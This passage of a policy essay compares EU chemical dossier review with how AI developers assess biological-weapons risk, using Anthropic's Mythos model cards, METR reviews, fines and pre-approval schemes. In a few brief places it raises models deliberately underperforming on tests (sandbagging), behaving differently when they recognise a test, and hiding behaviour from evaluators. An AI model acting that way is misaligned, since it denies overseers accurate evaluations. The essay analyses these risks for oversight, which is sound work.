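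These are good reasons to doubt that the model can replace a leading specialist, but Anthropic adds that the participants generally used an earlier, "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The company says the weaknesses may be more pronounced in that version. Some of the evidence that Mythos 5.1 is not dangerous enough for CB-2 could therefore reflect flaws in the version tested. ECHA faces the same problem when a laboratory has tested something other than the registered substance.

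### Mythos 5.2

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main biology results from the newer model's card. In a similar exercise, teams worked for 16 hours on one of two scenarios, and no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5.

Assuming an eight-hour working day, the estimated speed-up rose from about four times to more than seven times between two models released seven weeks apart. The estimate is uncertain because the graders were guessing how long other people would have needed. Most participants thought the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model (13 of 16 in one scenario, 14 of 16 in the other), but they were also guessing. Anthropic could test this by giving some teams the same task without the model.

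Anthropic again pointed to poor judgement by Mythos 5.2, which cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. The teams also had trouble with the software around the model, which lowers the scores for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge.

Mowshowitz, a commentator who has reviewed many of these cards, agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably doesn't reach CB-2. But he objects that the numbers keep rising and Anthropic hasn't made clear what number would be high enough. He also doubts the method would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

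His first objection is the more damaging for a regulator. If a company doesn't say beforehand what result would change its mind, a reviewer can't show that the company should have reached a different conclusion. Anthropic does at least report its doubts, which chemical companies rarely do when they submit a weak read-across. It holds its judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and it called the CB-2 decision for the earlier Mythos 5 much less clear than for previous models.

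### What a reader can check

The public file answers some of a reviewer's questions. Others require the records of the tests, or the model.

| Question | Where to find the answer |
|---|---|
| Did the scores pass Anthropic's marks? | System card |
| Are the reported results consistent with the conclusion? | System card |
| Why did one chemist give the model a 0? | Records of the session |
| Did the weaknesses appear in most sessions or only a few? | Records of the sessions |
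| How often did automatic scoring reject a sound answer? | The model's answers, read by an expert |
| Did the tested version behave like the released one? | Both versions of the model |
| Would more time or computation raise the scores? | The model |
| Was the model underperforming deliberately? | The model, with deep access |

Even the first two rows are useful to a reviewer. The Mythos 5.1 card reports modest gains over Mythos 5, but it also reports that biologists who had tried both models rated the new one the same or lower. The new model scored slightly lower on the virology questions too. The gains must have appeared in other tests, and the reviewer would ask which ones.

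The records are harder to share than an animal study because they contain experts' attempts to plan a weapon. Anthropic can't publish them, but it could show them to outsiders with the right clearance and expertise, on the model of METR's access.

Members of the public can test the released model, but only through its safeguards, and the results may not last. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, repeatedly runs a set of 542 biology prompts on released models. In its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), one Anthropic model answered about 37 percent of the harmless prompts until early November and then about 57 percent. The test measures what a model refuses rather than what it can do. Still, a regulator that repeated a developer's test a month later could get a different result even if neither had made a mistake.

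### Who else looked

Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, though outside firms built several of them. The unsigned *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, which assesses the public evidence, agrees that the model probably doesn't reach CB-2. But the reviewers are highly concerned that Anthropic didn't ask a third party to assess the model's biological and chemical abilities before release or to verify its claims about the threshold.

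This is a little too strong, since Frontier Design Group ran the crop exercise and independent experts graded it. But the reviewers are right on the more important point, that an outside firm running one exercise isn't judging whether all the evidence supports the conclusion. SecureBio has made that broader judgment for one of Anthropic's Risk Reports, using non-public material, and the reviewers want the same for every major release.

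Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that Frontier Design and METR had tested the model before release. METR (2026) looked only at whether the model was speeding up AI research, not at biology. A statement that external evaluators tested a model therefore does not show that any of them examined a particular risk. METR had ten business days of access for its capability tests, half the time considered appropriate for most tests under the EU Code, and it did not try to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic could also edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

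### No guideline, no dose, no pass mark

ECHA can compare an animal study with a test guideline that specifies details such as the species, the number of animals, the choice of doses and what the laboratory must examine. Good laboratory practice lets an inspector trace a result back to the raw data. These standards let a reviewer who has never visited the laboratory recognise a poor study, though they don't guarantee a correct result.

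Developers have no agreed equivalent for biological weapons. Anthropic chooses its tests and changes them as models improve. It recently updated the software for the virology questions and considers the old and new versions comparable. Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on the old version (0.59 to 0.56) but lower on the new one (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic reasonably attaches no importance to these small differences, but the reversal shows that a gap of a few points can mean little.

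The effort a tester puts into drawing out a model's ability is the closest equivalent to a dose. A model usually does better with more computation, better tools and more attempts. Too little effort can make a capable model look harmless, just as a toxic substance can look harmless if the doses are too low.

One of the two modelling tests shows the problem. People had two to three hours for the task, while the model had two hours for using its tools, access to a graphics processor and a million tokens, the small pieces of text in which a model reads and writes. The reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 card put the price of those tokens at $50 and the pay of a suitable scientist at $150 to $250 an hour. They estimate that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. (On those prices alone the ratio would be 6 to 15, but the model also had the processor.)

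A limit like this makes sense if the question is whether a model can match a person under similar conditions. It makes much less sense for CB-2, which is about a well-funded team that could easily spend more than $50. The reviewers suggest increasing the budget or publishing how the score changes with it. Publishing the scores at different budgets would give readers something like a dose-response curve. They could have some confidence in the result if the score had stopped rising by a million tokens, but if it was still rising, they would know that the test had ended too early.

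Anthropic also sets its own pass marks, and some are odd. In the DNA screening test, a model that succeeded with nine of the ten targets would still fall below the "low concern" level, which requires all ten. The company plans to drop this test because it doubts that the results show whether the designs would work.

The developer can also change the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for new weapons among the changes to its policy. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' documents, the old description focused on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new one focuses on whether the model could replace a world-leading specialist.

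Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording sounds harder to meet. The company believed that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, yet placed it below CB-2. A reader with only the older description might have expected the model to reach CB-2.

### A trial with 153 novices

The closest equivalent to an animal study in this field is a trial in which people do real laboratory work. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices a series of biology tasks in a laboratory and randomly assigned some of them help from AI models available in mid-2025. The help did not significantly change how many completed a core set of tasks. Both groups had little experience, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale.

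This is good evidence against the idea that those models could turn any beginner into a competent laboratory worker, but weaker evidence that they gave no help. If one novice in twenty can finish the core tasks unaided and AI doubles that to one in ten, a trial with about 76 people in each group would miss the improvement roughly four times out of five, because only about four people would finish in one group and eight in the other.

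The trial is even weaker evidence about Opus 5.5, which came out more than a year after the models tested. Applying the result to a newer model would be a read-across from a weaker product to a stronger one, which is the risky direction. The trial also can't settle any question about CB-2, which concerns well-funded teams rather than beginners.

Results on computer-based tests were very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI answered over 17 percent of questions correctly, compared with about 5 percent for novices with only the internet. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure seems to be an odds ratio, and accuracy was about three and a half times as high. The exception was a long-form virology test, on which the novices without AI did about as well (0.58 against 0.53).

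The two studies don't contradict each other, because people can know the right answer and still fail in the laboratory. A developer therefore can't infer laboratory success from high scores on written tests, such as Anthropic's automated tests for CB-1, but it also can't safely dismiss those scores because of one trial with older models. Given that uncertainty, treating Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 is right.

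Repeating the laboratory trial for every release would be slow. Hong and colleagues published theirs in February 2026, when developers had already replaced many mid-2025 models. Anthropic may skip trials of how much a model helps people when a new model doesn't push the frontier, because the result is unlikely to change its assessment. Skipping the trial is reasonable for one small step, but after several, the last proper trial may have tested a model that nobody uses any more.

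### Declare and justify

In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a rule that would make gaps like these easier to find. It would require developers to list the assumptions behind their tests and justify each one. Outside experts would review the justifications, and developers would publish them unless doing so was dangerous. If the tests revealed unacceptable danger, or the developer couldn't justify its assumptions, regulators could require the developer to stop.

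The paper starts from a gap in the usual reasoning. A developer tests a model on stand-ins for the dangerous task, sees it do badly, and concludes that the model is safe to release. For an existing model, this reasoning holds only if the developer has thought of all the relevant ways to cause harm, the stand-ins are good, and the testers have drawn out the model's full ability.

Anthropic's file does fairly well on the first assumption. Its experts examined the whole process of developing a weapon, not just single questions. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify this assumption for misuse by people, provided their experts can find every route an attacker could. The public can't check the list of routes, since publishing it would help attackers.

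The file is weakest on its second assumption. A bad result on a stand-in task is reassuring only if anyone who could do the real task could also do the stand-in. Anthropic concedes that the DNA screening test may reject approaches that would work, so a model could fail it and still be dangerous. The 16-hour exercises have a similar flaw, because a well-funded team would have months to correct the model's mistakes, and a plan that scored 3 out of 10 for feasibility after two days could be much better after a year.

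On the third, Anthropic deserves credit for testing a version without the usual refusals, which gives its testers a better chance than most attackers would have. That version still sometimes refused dangerous biology tasks or did poorly on them, though the company believes this didn't significantly affect its conclusions. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that this may be more common than it believes.

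Barnett and Thiergart list seven more assumptions for predicting the dangers of future models. One is that warning signs will appear early enough for a developer to stop before the dangerous ability arrives. They think nobody can yet justify this robustly. Mowshowitz makes the same point about Mythos 5.2 when he worries about a sudden jump.

Anthropic's cards already contain most of what a list of assumptions would include, but readers have to collect it from remarks scattered through the results. Putting it in one place would take the company little work. The EU Code already requires something similar, since developers must state in a Model Report what would undermine their reasons for going ahead.

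Giving a regulator the power to stop development is a much bigger step. Barnett and Thiergart say that developers can't currently justify many of the assumptions, so a regulator that applied the rule strictly would probably have had to block Mythos 5.2 and every rival of similar strength. Someone who thinks the danger is great enough may welcome that result, but it amounts to a pause in development and needs its own defence. A regulator could require the list without deciding whether a pause is justified.

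It could also ask for better evidence, as ECHA does in a draft decision. For this file, it might order Anthropic to state what result would have put Mythos 5.2 above CB-2, rerun the modelling test with ten times and a hundred times as many tokens, and repeat the 16-hour exercise with some teams working without the model. Anthropic could answer the first request in a paragraph. Repeating the exercise would take a few dozen biologists two days, far less time than the year or more that a chemical company may get for a single study in pregnant rats.

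## What the cases share and where they differ

The four opening questions apply to both the file on solvent S and Anthropic's file on biological weapons. The table lists the answers for all seven cases.

| Case | Is the file complete? | Is the evidence adequate? | Is it true? | Does anything happen if it is not? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' own classifications | Nobody approves entries before they appear | Nobody checks routinely | Inspectors found 17% of mixtures wrongly classified in 2018 | The EU can override a supplier, but sets only about 40 classifications a year |
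| ECHA's checks | ECHA checks every new dossier | ECHA checks a selection | ECHA asked for 12 audits of studies in 2025 | ECHA can order missing data but not a new classification |
| The German review | The dossiers had already passed ECHA's check | At least 46% failed on some endpoint in the middle tonnage band, and 61% in the upper band | In 28% of key studies sampled, the test material did not match the substance | Nothing, because the verdicts had no legal effect |
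| Enforcement of ECHA's decisions | The decision lists what is missing | 30% of cases still fell short in 2024 | ECHA again relies mostly on the company's summary | National authorities can impose penalties, but the registration normally stays valid |
| EU Model Reports | The Code prescribes five parts | The AI Office can judge this but has announced no verdict | The AI Office can test the model but has announced no test | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or a recall, neither used so far |
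| US state laws and resident evaluators | Illinois requires an audit from 2028 | METR found one of Anthropic's claims poorly supported | METR can see internal records | State fines of up to $3 million; METR can only publish |
| Anthropic's biological-weapons assessment | Anthropic decides what to include | Good for the lower threshold, weaker for the higher one | Readers would need the test records or the model | Nothing, unless a regulator takes it up |

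Chemicals regulators can more easily judge whether a company's evidence is adequate, because REACH lists the studies a dossier needs. AI regulators have no such list, and METR needed specialists to explain why a staff survey could not support Anthropic's claim.

AI regulators could be better able than chemicals regulators to check whether a company's test results are correct. Chemicals regulators rarely check a result by repeating the test, because an animal study can take more than a year. An evaluator with access to an AI model can start testing immediately, and can test an exact copy, whereas a chemical sample may contain impurities. The evaluator still has to know which tests to run and whether the developer has supplied the right version.

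### Parts that match

A REACH dossier and a Model Report both set out the company's evidence and its reasons for thinking the product acceptable. Under REACH, suppliers of the same substance register it jointly, so one supplier has to take account of another's unfavourable study. An AI model usually has only one developer, and no rival holds test results for it. External evaluators are the nearest substitute, but the developer usually chooses them.

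Read-across and the "similarly safe or safer" exemption both let a company rely on evidence about another product. The AI rule is stricter. It normally requires the reference model to have had its own full assessment, which prevents long chains of comparisons. The two also differ in how reliably a reviewer can check why two products should behave alike. A toxicologist can investigate whether the body breaks down solvents S and T in the same way, but nobody has an equally reliable way to predict which change in training will give a model a dangerous ability.

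The Code's five-part template would make a completeness check easy, and software could do most of it. But ECHA needs this check because it receives so many submissions, while an office with 60 reports can have someone read them. ECHA can also refuse to register an incomplete dossier, whereas the AI Office has no equivalent step before a model's release.

Harmonised classification is the hardest part to match. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would have government agencies set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would require particular safeguards, as US biosafety levels do for laboratories. Developers could not move these government thresholds themselves. The thresholds correspond to the criteria in CLP, such as the 300 mg/kg boundary for solvent S.

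A harmonised classification goes further, because the authorities apply the criteria to a particular substance. The AI equivalent would be an official finding that a particular model, such as Mythos 5.2, had reached the threshold. The EU took about three years to classify titanium dioxide, and the courts later annulled the result. At that speed, a developer would have replaced its model long before the authorities issued a finding on it.

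A threshold also needs an agreed way to measure whether a product has reached it. For acute toxicity, the law sets both the threshold and the measure. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that AI developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. If a regulator set the threshold but left those decisions to the developer, the developer could still influence whether its model was found to have reached it.

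### Earlier comparisons with REACH

Little has been written on REACH as a model for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, reports that researchers usually draw lessons for domestic safety rules from nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, discuss REACH in one paragraph as an example of a registry. They mention that ECHA and the member states evaluate submissions, but don't say how few they evaluate.

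*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) borrows a narrower idea from REACH, which distinguishes scientific research, normally on less than a tonne of a substance a year, from research to develop a product. The paper suggests that work on scaling up AI capabilities could count as product research. How such work is classified could affect how much of a developer's internal work the AI Act's research exemptions cover.

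The most direct comparison is a blog post by Dodds (2020), *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, which he calls a thought experiment. He discussed particular applications, such as facial recognition and self-driving cars, and suggested that companies should register their systems, test them by agreed protocols and document their safety to agreed standards.

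Dodds was most interested in the REACH rules on sharing data, which spare animals from repeated tests and let companies split the cost. AI companies could likewise pool their training data. He acknowledged that this might encourage companies to collect data that society would rather restrict, and that few applications may need data similar enough to share.

For the most capable models, sharing the cost of tests looks more useful than sharing training data. A laboratory trial with novices is slow, and several developers could jointly pay for one that included all their models. Dodds also suggested that companies might eventually have to let others reuse their trained models, much as other manufacturers can make a medicine after a time. That would be a bad rule for models that can help make weapons, because nobody can recall the copies once others have them.

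### Stable substances and updated models

A sound 1995 study of solvent S is still good evidence today, because the molecule hasn't changed. An assessment of an AI model can become outdated when the developer retrains it, or when users give it better tools or more computation. Even a change in what the model refuses matters to anyone testing the public version, as SecureBio's repeated tests showed.

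AI files therefore need much more frequent updates than chemical files get. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers confirm or correct their registry entries every six months, the same interval the Code uses.

Once people have copied an AI model's downloadable weights, the developer can't retrieve them, just as a chemical company can't retrieve a solvent from groundwater. People with copies can also train the model further, much as a company mixes a solvent into its own product, so the developer's file may not describe the model they are using. In July the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, billed as the largest model with downloadable weights, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026).

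### Standard tests and changing ones

When ECHA orders a 90-day toxicity study, A and B may argue that they don't need it, but they have little room to dispute its design. An AI developer could dispute both the need for a test and its design. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) observes that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about the endpoint of a clinical trial or the standard for an aircraft. Rapid progress also makes an audit before release a "moving target".

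This weakens the case for copying REACH's list of required studies, but not for copying its rules on records. Good laboratory practice applies to many kinds of study, and an AI regulator could similarly require every developer to record the version tested, the number of attempts and the computation used, and to keep the raw results. These requirements would still make sense after the tests changed.

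### Tens of thousands of dossiers and a few dozen models

ECHA's compliance checks in 2025 covered almost 1,200 of roughly 68,500 registrations, or about 1.75 percent. At that rate, checking them all once would take 57 years. The year was unusually slow, but the rate was still below 3 percent in 2024, when ECHA checked almost 2,000 registrations, according to Bergeson & Campbell. In 2023 it checked more than 1,750, according to JD Supra.

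A dossier that looks suspicious and covers an important substance is much more likely to be checked than these averages suggest. But most companies can expect to go many years without a check.

At ECHA's pace, the AI Office's unit of 36 people could read all the reports and updates on frontier models, estimated earlier at 60 a year. Testing the claims would take more work. METR spent about 27 person-weeks on a single question at Anthropic. If the office did something similar once a year for each of the Code's four risks at 15 developers, it would need 1,620 person-weeks, or about 37 people working 44 weeks each. That would leave nobody in the unit to investigate incidents or negotiate with developers.

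Britain's experience shows that having few files to check helps a regulator but doesn't guarantee that it will choose the right ones. By the end of 2025, HSE had checked 48 percent of the eligible dossiers in the lowest tonnage band, but only one of the six registered at 1,000 tonnes or more. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by checking many simple updates to small models while the strongest model remained unchecked.

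### Years per case and months between releases

ECHA can take 12 months to draft a decision on one dossier. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 came out seven weeks apart, and at that pace a developer could release seven models in those 12 months.

An order about a particular model would often arrive too late, but an order about the developer's methods could still be useful. If the regulator found that a million tokens was too small a budget for a modelling test, it could require a larger budget for the next model as well. ECHA has less opportunity to do this, because most of its orders concern missing information on one substance.

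Speed also affects the right to be heard. The time A and B get to comment and appeal is reasonable for a solvent that will be sold for decades. For an AI model, the regulator may have to impose temporary limits while the developer argues its case, and lift them quickly if the developer is right.

### Harm that builds up and harm that comes at once

Late checks are much more useful for many chemicals than for a dangerous AI model. Suppose a badly labelled solvent would harm the same number of people every year for 30 years. If a regulator corrects the label after three years and this stops all further harm, it prevents 90 percent of the total. But if an AI model helps someone cause an epidemic within a month of its release, correcting its hazard assessment after three years prevents none of that harm.

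Slow harm can still be enormous. Legal Planet's *Everywhere and Forever All at Once* (2024), an essay about long-lasting industrial chemicals, cites a study that attributed 5.5 million premature deaths a year to lead, about six times as many as earlier estimates. People had used lead for centuries before researchers made this estimate. When harm is slow, regulators may have plenty of time to act but not notice that they need to.

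*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that new chemicals and pesticides are a closer match for AI than aviation or nuclear test reactors, because both chemicals and AI can spread widely and quickly and the damage is hard to repair. The argument is persuasive about the reach of the harm, but it doesn't justify using ECHA's timetable for AI, where the harm may be complete before the first draft decision. The break-in at Hugging Face happened before any release, so even a check on release day would have come too late.

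### When a fine deters

A company tempted to do a poor assessment can compare what it would save with the fine it can expect. The fine deters the company if

p × d × F > C

where p is the chance that the regulator reviews the file, d is the chance that a review detects the poor assessment, F is the fine and C is the saving.

Suppose a company would save €20 million by cheating, and a review has a 50 percent chance of detecting it. For a company with €30 billion in turnover, a fine of 3 percent is €900 million, which deters cheating once the chance of review exceeds 20 ÷ (0.5 × 900), or 4.4 percent. A company with €1 billion in turnover faces a fine of at most €30 million. Even if the regulator reviews every file, the expected fine is only €15 million, which is less than the €20 million saved.

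| Fine | Expected fine if the regulator reviews 1.75% of files | Expected fine if it reviews all of them | Review rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| €900 million | €7.9 million | €450 million | 4.4% |
| €30 million | €0.26 million | €15 million | No rate is high enough |
| €3 million | €0.03 million | €1.5 million | No rate is high enough |

The inputs are illustrative, and developers don't publish what they would save by testing less. A smaller company would probably save less than €20 million. If it saved €5 million, the €30 million fine would deter it once the review rate exceeded a third.

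At ECHA's rate of review, even the €900 million fine would not be enough. The fine in the bottom row is close to the highest state fine in the US, and on these numbers a fine of that size would make little difference at any rate of review.

The formula also underestimates the review rate needed, because it assumes that the regulator always imposes the full fine when it finds a problem. If the Commission did so in only one case in ten, the rate needed for the €900 million fine would rise from 4.4 to 44 percent. National authorities' treatment of chemical companies suggests this is a serious concern.

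Detection depends on what the reviewer can see. The Next Web reported in July that the AI Office and its evaluators had struggled to access some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. If d falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the necessary review rate rises to 22 percent. Tips from outsiders could raise d again, and Mätzler notes that the office has opened a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on the models.

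The largest uncertainty is how much a developer saves by skipping a difficult test, because skipping it may also let the developer release its model weeks before a rival. If the early release were worth €500 million, the €900 million fine would not deter the developer even if every file were reviewed. A recall would be a stronger deterrent in this case, because the developer would lose the sales it had gained by releasing early. Fines of any size would still not prevent honest mistakes.

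### Filing and checking

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) make the case for letting developers assess their own models while a regulator checks the files. They argue that nobody yet understands the risks well enough to write detailed rules, and that developers are best placed to invent better safety practices. A regulator may not know how to design the right test but can still recognise a bad argument. Schuett and colleagues therefore recommend starting with broad principles and close oversight, and making the rules more specific as knowledge improves.

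METR's reviews support the claim about bad arguments. METR could explain what was wrong with Anthropic's survey without a rule on surveys.

ClientEarth's *No data, no market* (2023) gives the best reason for doubt. It argues that the principle in its title was never put into practice for chemicals, partly because the information requirements were too vague and didn't cover all substances. The German review found large gaps even where the law named the required study. An AI developer given only a principle would have more room to argue that a weak test was enough.

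Supporters can reply that REACH's worst problems came from the number of files and the lack of consequences, and that the EU has a chance to avoid both when regulating AI. This is a good reply if the regulator has enough staff. Schuett and colleagues make their recommendation conditional on close oversight and urgent hiring. Without these, broad principles would leave developers largely to regulate themselves.

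### Independent testing

The obvious remedy for those who don't trust the developer's evidence is to have somebody else produce it. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examined nine auditing systems, most of them American, in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Government bodies were more closely involved where the possible harm to outsiders was great, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive, and claims were costly to verify, and also where a few companies dominated the market.

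Frontier AI fits this description better than chemicals do. Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take part directly in tests that need deep access to a model, and private firms under public supervision to handle simpler tests and audits of management and security. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees. Their study describes how governments divide the work but does not show which division prevents the most accidents, so it is only moderate evidence for copying the pattern.

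Other proposals would give private bodies a larger role. *Regulatory Markets* (2026) proposes a middle way between state regulation and industry standards, because governments lack technical knowledge and standards set by industry have no democratic legitimacy. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that independent auditors can verify limits on development as well as on release. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has instead proposed putting EU safety teams inside developers' laboratories.

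The main objection is that making the assessor independent doesn't improve the test. If nobody knows how to measure whether a model can replace a leading weapons specialist, an outsider may get the answer wrong too. Testing can also cause accidents, as the UK AI Security Institute found.

But a second team can look for what the developer overlooked, and the same British test revealed behaviour that the model's own answers would have hidden. Independent testing is worthwhile before the science is settled, provided the testers contain the model properly and don't present a good result as proof of safety.

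### Approval before release

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine that its own laboratory had checked for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. More than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (2024) uses this case to argue that AI developers should need a regulator's approval, as makers of drugs and aircraft do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that many industries accepted strict outside oversight only after a disaster.

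The scheme in *Certified Safe* would require a developer to get permission before training a very large model. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment for each one. The regulator would then verify the results and set the conditions for release. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, also supports mandatory vetting in the US and calls the $15 million budget of CAISI, the federal testing centre, too small for systematic assessments.

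Requiring approval before release removes much of a developer's incentive to delay producing evidence, because it can't earn anything from the model until it has done so. Before REACH, the EU checked every new chemical, which worked well until there were too many to check. Frontier models aren't yet numerous enough to cause that problem.

Opponents worry about the power this would give officials. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warns that a government could use approvals to punish companies it dislikes, and considers this danger especially high for a product people use to express themselves. In another article, Cato describes how Anthropic shut down models because it found a sudden government order, based on export controls, too complex to carry out. Cato complains that the industry has no clear public standard for a "safe" or "dangerous" model. In *Pre-Approval for AI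 Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026), the Center for Data Innovation prefers voluntary testing, in which companies and officials learn from each other.

The complaint about standards is the strongest of these, and supporters of approval largely accept it. *Certified Safe* lists writing the requirements and designing reliable experiments among the main difficulties, and calls for work on both to begin before approval becomes compulsory. The danger of political abuse is a reason to limit the regulator's power. A law could let a release go ahead unless the regulator objected by a deadline and gave reasons that a court could review. The American drug law of 1938 gave officials 60 days to reject a drug, and Congress extended the deadline to 180 days in 1962.

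Even a short deadline could delay a release. Four weeks would be more than half the time between Anthropic's two autumn releases, although the company could work on its next model while it waited. A regulator that can't yet define a dangerous model would also have to decide how to handle doubtful cases. It would either approve most of them, which adds little safety, or block most of them, which comes close to the pause that Barnett and Thiergart's rule would probably cause.

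### Publication alone

The lightest option is to make developers disclose their assessments and leave the judgement to others. California's law is close to this, but it also requires developers to follow their own frameworks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that a regulator could require developers to file a safety argument without having the power to restrict the model. Officials would still learn what the leading companies do, which would help them write better rules later.

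McKernon and colleagues similarly propose a registry without licences or mandatory standards. They would keep much of it confidential, fine developers that didn't register, and require companies to verify that any model they use is registered. Developers would disclose more to the government than to the public, but the registry would likewise cost them little, since they would mostly report information they already have.

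Martino Lena suggests a public list of the choices behind a safety claim, such as when the developer decided to stop testing. Developers could still make their own choices, but outsiders could compare them. If four companies tested their models with access to tools and a fifth didn't, the fifth would at least have to explain why.

Outsiders can't check much of what they read. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and nobody should publish experts' attempts to plan a biological weapon. Publication is therefore least useful for the most dangerous abilities. Disagreements can also stay visible in CLP's public inventory for years without anyone resolving them.

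*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) suggests that courts could compare a developer's documentation with its competitors', so a company that tested less than the others would risk losing a lawsuit. This would give published files some consequences without a large regulator. But people could sue only after someone had been harmed, and they would have to connect the harm to the model. In 2001 the Commission found that people injured by chemicals could rarely make that connection.
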